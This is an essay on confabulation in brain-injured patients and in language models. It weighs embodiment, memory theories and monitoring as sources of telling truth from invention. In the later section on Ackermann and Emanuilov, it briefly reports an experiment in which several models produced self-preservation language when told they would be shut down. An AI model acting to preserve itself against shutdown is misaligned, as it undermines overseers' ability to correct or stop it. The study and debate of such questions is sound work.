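# Do a body and continuous memory let people tell truth from confabulation, and could language models gain the same ability?

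## What confabulation is and what telling it from truth involves

Confabulation is sincerely saying things without an adequate basis for them. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described it in the nineteenth century in patients with severe memory loss, and for most of its history the word was used mainly in neurology. More recently, some researchers have applied it to the errors of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can produce an invented answer as fluently as a correct one. Most people can usually tell what happened to them from what they imagined. Researchers disagree about whether this ability comes from a body, a continuous memory, a separate checking process or other people, and so about what a language model would need in order to have it. They disagree partly because they use the same words in different senses.

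### A patient and a definition

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement in the early 2000s. He had been drinking a bottle of whisky a day, and doctors diagnosed Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, in which a lack of vitamin B1 damages the brain and impairs memory far more than other thinking. C gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. He said his brother had emigrated, although his brother was visiting him every week. About ten weeks into his stay in a central London hospital, he said he had been there for two days and that it was near the coast of Essex. A good deal of what he said had once been true. For example, he said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, when he had actually done that job thirty years earlier.

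Kopelman also gave C the Confabulation Battery, a set of questions about a person's own life, the date and place, and general knowledge. C scored 11 for confabulation on particular events in his life and 9 on date and place, while two healthy people of his age scored zero on both. On general knowledge, C scored 2 and the healthy pair averaged 5. Two people make a very small comparison group, but the pattern suggests that C differed from healthy people in giving wrong answers about his own life, since they also give wrong answers about public facts.

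Clinicians usually sort such statements into two types. Provoked confabulations come in response to direct questions, and spontaneous ones come without any outside prompt, as *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* puts the distinction. A patient may also act on a spontaneous confabulation. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a burst aneurysm, who kept leaving her therapy sessions because she was convinced that she had patients to see. Spontaneous confabulation usually fades within three years, according to Kopelman, and often leaves the provoked kind behind. The sorting is rough: *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* points out that a number of confabulations fit neither type. (What causes any of them is a separate dispute.)

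A confabulation can happen to be true, which is a problem for the many clinical authors who have defined confabulation roughly as a false memory that the speaker believes. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, discusses an imagined patient who has lost access to the facts of his own life and who, when asked his age, happens to give the right number. The process is the same as when he gets it wrong. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* also argues that the same process can produce both true and false statements, so falsity can't be what makes them confabulations.

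In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) argues that people confabulate when they tell and believe a story that the relevant evidence does not support. Bernecker thinks this fails to separate confabulation from memory, because a genuine memory can lack justification and a confabulation can have some. On his causal account, a person confabulates when what they seem to remember doesn't depend in the right way on anything they experienced earlier. Had the earlier experience been different, they might well have told the same story. For most purposes, a definition close to Bortolotti's is enough: a confabulation is a statement made without adequate basis in memory or evidence, without intent to deceive, and without awareness that the basis is missing.

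Confabulation differs from lying because a liar knows that what they say is false. It is harder to distinguish from ordinary error, and Bortolotti uses two cases to show the difference. They are based on an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson, in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings, tended to take the pair furthest to the right, and then explained the choice by colour or softness. Suppose that Sylvia takes the right-hand pair because she believes it is the brightest, and says so. She is wrong about the stockings but right about her reason, so she has only made a mistake. Roberto takes the same pair because of its position but gives the same explanation as Sylvia, so he is confabulating. A listener who has only the explanation can't tell whether the speaker is mistaken or confabulating, and anyone reading a language model's output is in the same position.

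False memory is a wider category than confabulation. Anyone can misremember a detail of a real event, and *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* notes that false recall is universal, while most work on confabulation concerns patients. The two are hard to separate in cases like C's, where the person places real events in the wrong decade. On Bernecker's account, delusions typically clash with the person's other beliefs and always resist counterevidence, whereas a confabulation may fit with those beliefs. A hallucination, unlike a confabulation, is a perception. Someone who hallucinates a voice hears it without any sound causing it, but C wasn't seeing or hearing anything when he said that his brother had emigrated.

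### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the function's billions of numerical weights so that it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in an enormous body of text. Further training, some of it on human ratings, makes the model more likely to give answers that people find helpful. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. To write an answer, software runs the function, picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is partly random, so the same question can yield different answers. The software doesn't look anything up unless developers add a search tool. The function also computes intermediate numbers, called activations, which experimenters can change. In concept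 injection, they add the activation pattern for a concept to test whether the model can detect it.

During a conversation, the model has only its weights and the text in its context window, which is the text it can read while producing its next words. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents and the model's own earlier replies in a single sequence, with markers to show whose turn is whose. A developer can write words into the model's turn as though the model had produced them, which engineers call prefill. The conversation doesn't change the weights, so the next one starts without a trace of it unless software has stored a note and puts it back into the window. Many chatbots now have a "memory" that works roughly this way. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this memory as limited, explicit and under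 the user's control, and as separate from any continuously updated model of the self.

### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

Engineers usually call a model's fluent falsehoods hallucinations. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulations" for a narrower class of claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the model's random picks. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, it sometimes names the right mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The paper distinguishes confabulation from consistent errors learned from bad training data, deception in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. De Boer and colleagues agree that errors learned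 from bad data are not confabulation, and call a model that makes them misinformed.

Checking for arbitrariness resembles Bernecker's causal test, since an answer that changes with the random seed doesn't depend on the fact it is supposed to report. But arbitrariness is only a symptom of confabulation, and it can be absent. A model might invent the same non-existent reference every time, and repeated questioning would then reveal nothing wrong. The correct answers about sotorasib are also confabulated if the model is guessing, like the patient's lucky answer about his age.

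The main argument for replacing the word "hallucination" is that it describes the wrong kind of failure. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that it implies perception, and even consciousness, whereas a language model has no senses to be deceived and is making things up. The psychiatrist Joseph Thornton made a similar complaint in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reported. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, again objects that "hallucination" places the error in perception, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth told the Polish radio journalist Grzegorz Jasiński that models that write nonsense are simply confabulating. De Boer and colleagues make an exception for speech-recognition systems such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turn sound into text and sometimes transcribe words during silence or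 noise. They find "hallucination" more fitting there because the system has an input to get wrong, though they deny that it hears anything.

"Confabulation" is the better word, but it isn't neutral. Smith and colleagues themselves define it as producing a false memory, and a language model has no episodic memory, meaning memory of particular events in one's own past. De Boer and colleagues say the "gaps" a model fills are limits in what its training data contained or its weights encoded. They confine the likeness to observable behaviour, since patients and models both fill gaps with coherent material but do so by quite different mechanisms. Evidence about patients can therefore suggest tests for models but can't establish their results. Model confabulation also resembles the provoked type more than the spontaneous one, if only because a model produces nothing until it has some text to continue.

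### Three abilities that come apart

Telling truth from confabulation sounds like one skill, and much of the debate treats it as one. There are at least three.

People can often tell whether they perceived something or generated it themselves, for example by imagining it. Psychologists call this skill reality monitoring. It is part of source monitoring, the broader skill of working out where a piece of information came from, such as sight, hearsay or one's own thought.

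People can also, sometimes, tell true claims from false ones.

They can also tell what they know from what they don't. This shows when they say "I don't know" at the right moments, and when they are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains calibration with a weather forecast. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance.

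Each can fail without the others failing. A man infers from the car in the drive that his neighbours are back from holiday, and a week later he seems to remember his wife telling him so. His belief is true and he had good reason for it, but he has mistaken his own inference for something his wife said. In Bernecker's milder example, a person credits a friend with a bit of trivia that came from a newspaper. A student may correctly remember reading a date in an encyclopedia but be wrong about the date because it was a misprint. The patient who happens to give his correct age has said something true without knowing it. The forecaster can't say whether it will rain tomorrow, but she knows how uncertain she is.

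The Confabulation Battery tests the last of these abilities with questions to which the normal reply is "I don't know". In reply to one, C said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. On such questions about events in his own life, C scored 5 for confabulation and the two healthy people averaged 2, so even healthy people don't always admit that they don't know.

People ultimately want truth, but nobody can inspect a claim for truth directly. A person wondering whether something really happened has only the claim, any traces of its origin, and some sense of how well supported it is. To learn more, she has to look or ask. Telling true from false therefore depends heavily on outside checks and on the abilities to judge where a claim came from and how well supported it is. A theory of how people tell true from false has to explain where those checks and abilities come from.

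### What it would mean to be grounded

"Grounding" is the usual word for what models supposedly lack, and it covers two different things. Semantic grounding is whatever makes a system's words or internal states be about things in the world. Epistemic grounding is whatever lets a system tell its well-founded claims from its invented ones. C had lost epistemic grounding but kept semantic grounding. When he talked about his brother and about hospitals, he meant his brother and hospitals, and his words drew on six decades of living among such things. Even if an argument that models can't mean anything by "Paris" without senses is right, it doesn't by itself show that they can't tell a guess about Paris from a claim they have good grounds for.

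Embodiment and persistence might give a system epistemic grounding from the inside. Embodiment means having a body that acts on the world, senses the results and has internal states to keep within limits. Two bodily signals are particularly important, corollary discharge and interoception. Corollary discharge, or efference copy, is a copy of a motor command, or of its predicted effects, that goes to sensory areas and lets the brain discount sensations it caused itself. De Boer and colleagues mention the proposal that it also tags inner speech as one's own. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as hunger, heartbeat or fatigue. Persistence means being one system whose states and memories carry over between occasions and affect later behaviour. People have it by default, but language models mostly lack it between conversations.

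The claim that a body or a memory "grounds" the difference between truth and invention can be read in three ways. The strongest reading is that no system without a body (or without persistence) could tell the two apart, even in principle. A single clear counterexample would refute this, but a patient such as C isn't one, since a person with a body who confabulates shows only that having a body isn't enough. A weaker reading is that people acquire the ability by moving, sensing and remembering, which could be true even if some machine acquired it another way. The weakest is that a body or a memory is one useful aid among several, which can be tested by adding it and measuring how much the errors fall. Authors shift between these readings, often by giving evidence for how people do it and concluding that there is no other way.

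There are four competing views of how people tell truth from confabulation. The first is that they rely on the body, whose signals mark the difference between what happened in the world and what the brain produced by itself. The second is that they rely on continuous memory, because the same person persists over time and can compare a new claim with their own past. The third is that a distinct monitoring process judges where each thought or memory came from, and that body and memory at most supply the information it uses. The fourth is that people stay accurate in large part because other people contradict them and records outlast their memories.

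## The view that the body provides the check

Every moving animal has to work out whether a change in what it senses came from the world or from its own movement. An animal that couldn't do this would run from its own footsteps. Some neuroscientists, philosophers and critics of AI think that people tell truth from invention with a developed form of the same equipment, which a language model lacks. Supporters of this view rarely set out all of it at once. At full strength it runs as follows:

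1. An animal that acts has to separate the sensations it causes from those the world causes.
2. It does this by predicting what its own movements will feel like and crediting the rest to the world.
3. Acting also tests its other expectations, because a movement that relies on a false one tends to fail.
4. Failure costs the animal energy, pain or injury, so it has a reason of its own to be right.
5. Human thought, memory and language grew out of this equipment and still use it, so the same checks apply to ideas.
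6. A language model doesn't move or need anything, and it learned from text that other people selected.
7. It therefore has nothing of its own with which to tell a well-founded claim from an invented one.

Experiments support the claims about sensation well. The claim that thought still uses the same equipment matters much more, because without it a check on touch would not apply to beliefs about history.

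### How the brain discounts its own actions

Suppose a woman taps her left palm with her right forefinger. Her brain sends a motor command to the muscles and a copy to a forward model, circuits that predict what a movement will feel like. The forward model predicts the strength, place and time of the touch. When the finger lands, the brain compares the touch with the prediction, subtracts the predicted part, and attributes whatever remains to external causes. According to *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation*, the touch feels weaker only if both its place and time match the prediction.

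Let *s* be the strength of the signal from her palm and *p* the predicted strength. The remainder is *r* = *s* − *p*.

- She taps her palm and nothing else happens. The signal is 8, the prediction is 8 and the remainder is 0.
- A fly lands on the same spot as she taps. The signal is 11, the prediction is still 8, and she notices a remainder of 3, which is the fly.
- A friend taps her palm while she keeps still. The signal is 8, but without a command there is no prediction, so the remainder is 8 and the whole touch counts as the friend's.
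- She taps through a machine that delays the touch by a fifth of a second. The prediction of 8 applies to a moment when nothing arrives. When the touch does arrive, the prediction has lapsed and the remainder is 8, so her own tap should feel like someone else's.

*The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999) reports an experiment very like the last of these. People moved one robot with the left hand, and a second robot turned that movement into strokes of soft foam on the right palm. A computer delayed the strokes by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds or, in another condition, rotated their direction by 30, 60 or 90 degrees. People found the strokes more tickly as the delay grew from 0 to 200 milliseconds, and as the rotation grew from 0 to 90 degrees. The left hand always made the same movement and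 the right palm always received the same stroke, so the difference must come from how well the two matched, not from movement simply dulling the skin. *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000) reviews studies with the same pattern, in which a sensation is weakened less the further it departs from the prediction.

Blakemore and her colleagues also scanned six people's brains while foam on a pivoting rod, moved either by the person or by an experimenter, stroked their left palms. Areas that process touch responded less when people moved the rod themselves. Activity in these areas also tracked activity in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, but only during people's own strokes. This would be expected if the cerebellum supplies the prediction, though a correlation in six people is modest evidence. *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances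 Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch* provides better evidence, from magnetic recordings of the brain just before contact. The cerebellum's influence on the areas that process touch rose before people touched themselves, and rose less when they made a similar movement that matched the touch less closely.

*The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* reports the weakening in 98% of people, across a wide range of ages. However, *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation* describes a virtual reality experiment in which people's own actions dulled sounds but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, not touches. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* argues that the brain divides the incoming signal instead of subtracting from it. If so, the touch would be fainter but there would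 be no exact remainder, and the sums above would be only a rough guide. On either account, the brain uses its own commands to work out which sensations it caused.

### Acting as a test of beliefs

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, extend the argument from touch to knowledge in general. They draw on active inference, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and keeps its errors small by revising its model of the world or by acting to make the world fit the prediction. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of things the animal can't observe directly and of how those things change when it acts. If a man reaches for a cup he believes is behind his laptop and his hand closes on air, he has to change his mind, but someone who only reads the sentence "The cup is behind the laptop" gets no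 such correction.

Pezzulo and colleagues' most detailed example is navigation. As a rat moves about, some cells in its brain fire at particular places and others, called grid cells, fire at points in a regular lattice. Together they work as a map. Some of this activity appears before the animal has explored anywhere, and the researchers take this as a sign that the map is already largely in place and that movement then aligns it with the surroundings. On their account, an animal begins with brain activity, much of it unrelated to anything outside, and connects it to the world by acting.

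Language comes after physical experience, both in evolution and in a child's life. A child has handled and broken things before learning the word "fragile", so the word attaches to something the child already knows. Engineers who build robots on top of language models do the reverse, starting with text and adding vision and movement later. Pezzulo and colleagues call this training largely passive, because someone else chooses the data and the system doesn't seek it out.

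Most of Pezzulo and colleagues' argument concerns semantic grounding, but their account of curiosity bears more directly on telling knowledge from invention. To explore well, an animal has to estimate how much it would learn by looking in different places, which requires some estimate of what it doesn't know. They think an AI system would need a similar estimate to seek out information and calibrate its confidence. That seems right, but it gives the body a smaller role than the rest of their argument does. An estimate of one's own ignorance is as useful for deciding which book to open as for deciding where to walk, so it seems to depend more on a monitoring process than on a body.

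Active inference is also a problem for the idea that acting tests beliefs, because in the theory people can act to make a prediction come true. A woman who expects a quarrel with her sister may arrive in a temper and cause one. Her prediction came true, but she never found out whether her sister had wanted to quarrel. An action tests a belief only if the result would be different if the belief were false.

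Pezzulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether passive training will run into a fundamental limit, and that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space. Many biological details may turn out to be unnecessary. They write that nobody yet knows with confidence which features of animal learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution. They do not claim that a system must have a body to tell truth from invention.

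### Having something to lose

A second argument from the body concerns its internal state. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, including the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Marco Iacoboni, distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is the continuous tracking of one's own internal state. They argue that robotics has concentrated on the external kind and that current models lack the internal kind.

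Kadambi and colleagues distinguish interoception from the other senses because survival usually depends more directly on the body's condition than on what those senses detect. A person can live in bright or dim light, but a body temperature a few degrees out of range is dangerous. The brain therefore has to predict the body's condition with high precision, holding those predictions firmly, and act to keep the body within narrow limits. The researchers add that bodily signals give memories their emotional tone and influence how people form and recall them.

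In UCLA Health's press release *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, Iacoboni said that without internal consequences or constraints, an AI system has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors". Kadambi, in the same release, called the human body a built-in safety system that registers when a person is uncertain or depleted. For example, a tired climber who feels uneasy about a knot checks it again. A language model has no such unease, so on this argument it produces a wild guess as readily as a fact.

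Having a reason to avoid mistakes is different from being able to notice them. Models lack that reason, because being wrong poses no risk to them. But C, the patient in the London hospital, got hungry and tired like anyone else and had every reason to know where he was, and he still placed the hospital near the coast of Essex. The internal states that Kadambi and colleagues describe also don't provide a way to check beliefs. When the body gets cold, shivering brings it back into line with the brain's prediction, whereas checking a belief requires letting the evidence change the prediction.

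Few mistaken beliefs also lead to physical harm. Eating bad meat because it seemed fresh makes a person ill, but a person can believe the wrong date for the French Revolution for life without any physical effect. If such a mistake has consequences, it is usually because someone else notices it, and then other people provide the check.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "intrinsic". Developers can train a model with penalties for confident errors, but a supporter of the bodily view can reply that those penalties come from outside and stop when the training stops, whereas hunger belongs to the animal and continues. That difference is real, although the animal's hunger also has an outside origin, in evolution. Accuracy seems to depend on whether these pressures, whatever their origin, have left behind a signal that rises when a claim is doubtful. The UCLA researchers come close to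 accepting this, since the internal signals they propose for AI would track uncertainty and confidence without having to copy biology.

### Objections from life and meaning

Anil Seth, the neuroscientist who says that models confabulate, partly supports this view. In his interview with Jasiński, he said that brains look less like computers the more closely one examines them, both in their physical make-up and in what people mean by computation. He also linked consciousness, as we know it, to living systems. But he insisted that consciousness and intelligence are different, though they go together in humans. For him, consciousness is feeling and experiencing, and needn't involve being clever or using language. If he is right, a machine could in principle judge its own claims well without feeling anything.

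Enactivists make a broader objection. They hold that a mind is something a living creature does in the course of keeping itself alive, and that language is likewise something people do together. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that language models lack three things that human language requires:

- **Embodiment.** When words fail, people can fall back on experience they share, for instance by pointing at the thing they mean.
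- **Participation.** Speakers build a conversation together and repair it as they go. One study they cite found a request for clarification every 84 seconds on average.
- **Precariousness.** A living body is always at risk of falling apart and has to act to keep going, so things matter to it. Nothing is at risk for ChatGPT when it generates text.

They compare a chatbot to a video game that invents new landscape whenever the player walks on. The player never reaches the edge of the world, but a rock's surface blurs up close because there is no more detail to see. They say something similar happens when someone asks a model for specifics in a difficult field. They call this "fabrication" and reject the word "confabulation". They also apply "fabrication" to a model's accurate statements, because the same process produces those and the inaccurate ones.

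This last point matters most for telling truth from invention, but it is weaker than it looks. Although one procedure generates all of a model's text, the activity inside the model may differ between repeating something it learned thoroughly and making something up. If it does, the model might be able to use the difference, whether or not it cares about anything. Only experiments can settle that. Birhane and McGann's main conclusion, that present models aren't linguistic agents as people are, could be correct either way.

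Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, make the connection to false statements directly. They draw on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand things by already being involved with them, which means living in time, being in some mood, and caring how things turn out. They argue that a model has only relations between words. Their main example is a request to explain how Galileo's lessons about the heavens influenced Aristotle. A model may produce a fluent account because the two names occur in similar writing, even though it can give both men's dates correctly when asked. A human being, they say, would rule out the story from the start because Aristotle lived long before Galileo.

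Living through time gives a person the idea of before and after, but it doesn't supply anybody's dates. It rules the story out only for someone who knows that Aristotle lived some nineteen centuries before Galileo, which people learn from teachers and books. A child who had heard both names but no dates might well accept the story. The example also shows that a system can hold the facts that would expose an error and fail to use them.

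Ackermann and Emanuilov also argue that a model is bound to make things up because it can't decline to continue. It does have to produce a next word, but that word can begin "I don't know". They acknowledge that training on human ratings has tended to reward complete answers and penalise hesitation. That is a fault of training, and a body wouldn't obviously fix it.

Ackermann and Emanuilov offer thin evidence for so large a claim. They cite seven failures by OpenAI's GPT-4, one of which has Marie Curie discovering nuclear fission in 1950. They also sent twelve models a message about being shut down. Ten of them produced more language about preserving themselves when a fictional history of reasoning came before the message, and most produced less when reminded that they had no self or goals. This shows that a model's text follows its context, but without an embodied system for comparison,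 the experiment can't show that a missing body was the cause. When newer models avoid the Aristotle mistake, Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute the improvement to added "scaffolding" that hides the underlying defect. Unless they say in advance which successes would count against their theory, they can treat every failure as support for it and explain away every success. They do suggest a fairer test, which is to check whether errors cluster around time, mood and practical use in models without such additions. They also say that an artificial system needn't copy a biological body and might manage with synthetic substitutes for concern.

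### From sensations to beliefs

Corollary discharge lets a person tell who caused a sensation. Suppose a man reads aloud from a schoolbook that misprints the date of the Battle of Waterloo as 1816 instead of 1815. His brain predicts the sound of his voice, the sound arrives as predicted, and he correctly takes the voice to be his. Then his daughter reads him the same sentence. His brain has made no such prediction, and he correctly takes the voice to be hers. The comparison works both times, but he cannot tell from it that the date is wrong.

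This view is more useful for explaining reality monitoring. If the brain also tags inner speech as its own, a failure of that tagging may be part of why some people with schizophrenia hear their thoughts as voices. But such a tag wouldn't help a woman decide whether she had really been on holiday in Greece. Her brain would generate the memory itself whether she was remembering the holiday or making it up, so the tag "self-generated" would be correct in both cases.

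The best reply is that thought reuses the brain systems for movement and sensation while they are disconnected from the muscles and senses. Pezzulo and colleagues assemble a good deal of evidence for this. People imagine a movement with some of the same circuits that control it. In rats that had learned to change the pitch of a sound by holding down a lever, cells that normally map space fired at particular pitches. In another experiment, people drew inferences about fictional characters after learning how competent and popular each one was, and their brain scans showed a pattern like the one grid cells produce during navigation. Abstract thinking may therefore be a kind of navigation, and if it is, a bad inference might trigger the same error signal as a wrong turn.

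Disconnecting the machinery, however, removes what made it a check. In the earlier example, the remainder was the signal minus the prediction. A woman who only imagines tapping her palm may still have a prediction of 8, but there is no signal from the palm to subtract it from. People also seem to use the same machinery to remember their past and to imagine their future. This explains why they confuse the two better than it explains how they tell them apart.

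Offline simulation can still catch some errors. A man who imagines carrying his sofa up the stairs may realise that it won't go round the corner. A witness going over her evening may notice that she would have had to cross London in five minutes. Both learned what is possible from years of moving about in the world, and they can use that knowledge when they are only imagining or remembering. This check probably owes a lot to having a body, but it only rules out stories that clash with how the world works, so it would not rule out C's brother having emigrated.

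The bodily view is therefore most convincing as an account of how people learn that they can be wrong. A child who reaches for things and misses learns very early that the world doesn't always match her expectations. This leaves open whether a system could learn the same thing in another way, but the lesson doesn't obviously depend on muscles. It requires a prediction and some evidence that the prediction didn't produce. The child usually can't check a claim about last Tuesday against what she sees or feels now, so she has to rely on what remains of that day, in her memory or outside it.

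## The view that continuous memory provides the check

Supporters of the memory view think remembering differs from inventing because it draws on traces that events leave in the people who live through them. Someone who lived through last Tuesday carries traces of it, so what she says about that day can depend on what happened. She can also correct herself later if some of her claims turn out to be wrong. A language model that starts each conversation afresh keeps no traces of what it said or read in earlier ones, so it cannot draw on them or correct its mistakes in them.

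### Memory as a causal chain

The causal theory of memory, which the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out in "Remembering" (1966), builds on the natural thought that a woman remembers a dinner because she was there. On this theory, she remembers the dinner only if she experienced it, the experience left a trace in her, and the trace helps produce what she now recalls. *Remembering the Personal Past* adds that she must store the trace continuously from the dinner until she recalls it. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, say that the theory came to dominate the philosophy of memory partly because it seemed to separate remembering from imagining.

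Martin and Deutscher's best-known example is a painter who agrees to paint an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard in great detail, with a particular house and people. His parents recognise it as a farm he saw once as a child. The match is too close to be a coincidence, so Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering the farm, although he believes he invented it all.

They also describe the opposite case, which Bernecker retells. Kent has a car accident, and a second accident soon afterwards wipes out his memory of it. A hypnotist then makes him believe that he was in an accident at a certain time and place, and by coincidence the description fits the first accident. Kent's account is true and he thinks he remembers it. But he would give the same account if he had never been in the first accident, so he isn't remembering.

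These cases are awkward for anyone who thinks that memory itself provides the check. The painter has the causal chain without knowing it, and Kent wrongly thinks he has it. The chain may well be what makes something a memory, but a person can be wrong about whether it is there. To tell memories from inventions, people need a detectable sign of the chain, and the causal theory doesn't supply one.

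The causal chain also has to be of the right kind. Bernecker imagines Jane, who is severely depressed and whose memory turns every friendly encounter into an unfriendly one. She meets Jennifer, who dislikes her and shows it, and later recalls that Jennifer was unfriendly. Her belief is true, and the meeting caused it. But Jane would have recalled the same thing if Jennifer had been kind, so Bernecker denies that she remembers. His causal test requires that what she recalls would have differed if her experience had been different, across a wide range of possible experiences.

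A further difficulty is that many experiences can shape one trace. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, takes this objection from critics of the theory. A man who has eaten at the same restaurant twenty times may have a single blended trace of those evenings, so when he pictures the candle on the table, it is hard to say which evening he is remembering. Language models are an extreme case, because training on an encyclopedia article slightly changes a huge number of weights, and millions of other documents change the same weights. When the model later gives the right date for the Battle of Waterloo, a causal chain connects its answer to things people wrote about the battle, but there may be nothing in the model that corresponds to any one of them.

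### Memory as reliable imagining

In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian argues that to remember is to imagine the past in a reliable way. He thinks the system that people use to imagine next week's party also builds their memories of last week's, using information from past experience. That information often comes from the remembered event, but it doesn't have to, so remembering doesn't require a trace of the event. The system is reliable if it tends to produce mostly accurate scenes under normal conditions, and a person confabulates when it has stopped being reliable.

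Michaelian's main clinical example is SD, a patient with a severe head injury. When someone asked SD what he had done the day before, he said that he had won a running race and that his prize was a piece of meat, which was put on his right knee. SD had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race. He still had traces of his real past, but his brain was combining them in a way that was unlikely to yield the truth.

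Michaelian also argues that traces can't be what matters. Suppose that Smith, whose memory system is damaged, describes what he did yesterday. He has kept a trace of the dress his wife was wearing, but his brain makes up everything else, which by luck is all true. The account is accurate and yesterday's events helped to cause it, yet Smith clearly isn't remembering his day. A causal theorist therefore has to add that the process must be reliable. Michaelian thinks that adding this condition makes the requirement of a trace unnecessary.

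Bernecker replies that this leaves a striking correlation unexplained. If people's memories mostly match what happened to them, something must produce the match, and the obvious candidate is a causal process that runs from the event to the memory. Michaelian answers that people may also be able to imagine the future reliably, even though future events can't have caused what they imagine. They rely on rules of thumb and general knowledge, and he sees no reason in principle why they couldn't reconstruct the past in the same way.

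People can work out the ordinary parts of a past day from their habits. A woman who always walks to work along the canal can infer that she did so last Tuesday, but not that a heron was standing on the lock gate. If she reports the heron, and would not have reported it had it been absent, then some information about it must have reached her, either through her own memory or through someone else.

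Sarah Robins also defends the role of traces, using an error that is easy to produce in a laboratory. People study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later recall "sleep", which wasn't on it. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* reports her argument that they could make this mistake only if they had kept some information about the list. She calls the mistake misremembering, and contrasts it with confabulation, in which the person has kept nothing from the event. Michaelian accepts that retained information explains the mistake, but denies that every case of remembering has to involve such information.

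Robins holds that a confabulation must be false, whereas Michaelian and Bernecker think one can be true by chance. Michaelian and Bernecker disagree about whether reliable accounts without a memory trace count as confabulation.

Suppose Marta ate porridge on 95 of every 100 school mornings and toast on the other five. At forty, she seems to remember eating porridge on the morning of her first exam. Her brain has kept no trace of that morning, and she has unknowingly built the scene from what she knows about her childhood. She did in fact eat porridge that day. On Michaelian's theory she is remembering, because the scene is accurate and the process that built it produces accurate scenes about 95% of the time. On Bernecker's theory she is confabulating, because she would seem to remember porridge even if she had eaten toast.

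Marta's accuracy is 95% overall but 0% for the mornings when she had toast. A language model that fills in a typical detail is often like her, right about ordinary cases and wrong about exceptions. Michaelian's view is enough for someone who only wants to know how far to trust Marta in general, but Bernecker's test is better for someone who needs to know what she ate on the morning of the exam, because that requires information that depends on that morning.

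### Showing how one knows

If Marta's brother thinks she had toast that day, he will want to know how she can be so sure. The psychologists Johannes Mahr and Gergely Csibra, in *Why Do We Remember?* (2018), propose that people have episodic memory largely so that they can answer questions like this. Suppose two flatmates disagree about a loan. One says, "I paid you back," and adds that she handed over the money in the kitchen on Friday, just before he went out. By adding this, she tells him that she knows because she was there, and she gives him something specific to accept or dispute.

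Mahr and Csibra propose that people could hold beliefs about the past, such as that a debt was settled, without recalling any events. Recalling the event lets a person justify the belief to someone else, which is especially important where people have debts, promises and grievances. Mahr and Csibra also think that the sense of having been there helps people judge when they can claim to know something first-hand. Michaelian draws a related distinction between two things memory lets people know: what happened, and how they know it.

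The proposal would explain why people keep track of their grounds for a belief as well as the belief itself, but it doesn't guarantee that they get the grounds right. A vivid account of handing over money in a kitchen is persuasive whether or not it is true, and Kent would sincerely claim to know about his accident first-hand. If recall is partly a means of convincing other people, its accuracy depends on whether they can catch mistakes.

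### Living with one's mistakes

Supporters of the memory view can also argue that memory lets people learn from the consequences of what they say. Suppose a man tells his friends that a mountain path stays open until November, leads them up it in October and finds a locked gate. He remembers telling them it would be open, and he remembers getting the idea from a ten-year-old guidebook. So he drops the belief and trusts old guidebooks less from then on. Now suppose a chatbot gives the same advice, and the walkers reach the gate the next day, after the conversation has ended. Nothing in the model changes, and it may give the next user the same advice.

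This differs from the bodily argument about having something to lose, because the man needs only to find out what happened and connect it with what he said, whether or not he ends up cold or embarrassed. A body does make each mistake more harmful, and Park (2026), in *Position*, a paper about memory in AI, suggests that this is why animals evolved memory for single events. An animal can't safely eat a poisonous fruit hundreds of times before it learns to avoid it, so it has to remember one bad meal and apply the lesson to similar fruit.

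Experience doesn't always settle who was right. Bernecker describes a person who seems to remember putting a key in a drawer, opens the drawer and finds it there. Someone else might have put it there, so finding it doesn't prove the memory is genuine. Asking a friend relies on the friend's memory, which might also be wrong. Bernecker concludes that every attempt to confirm a memory is circular, because it depends on trusting some other memory. He is right that this rules out proof, but finding the key is still evidence, because an empty drawer would have counted against the memory.

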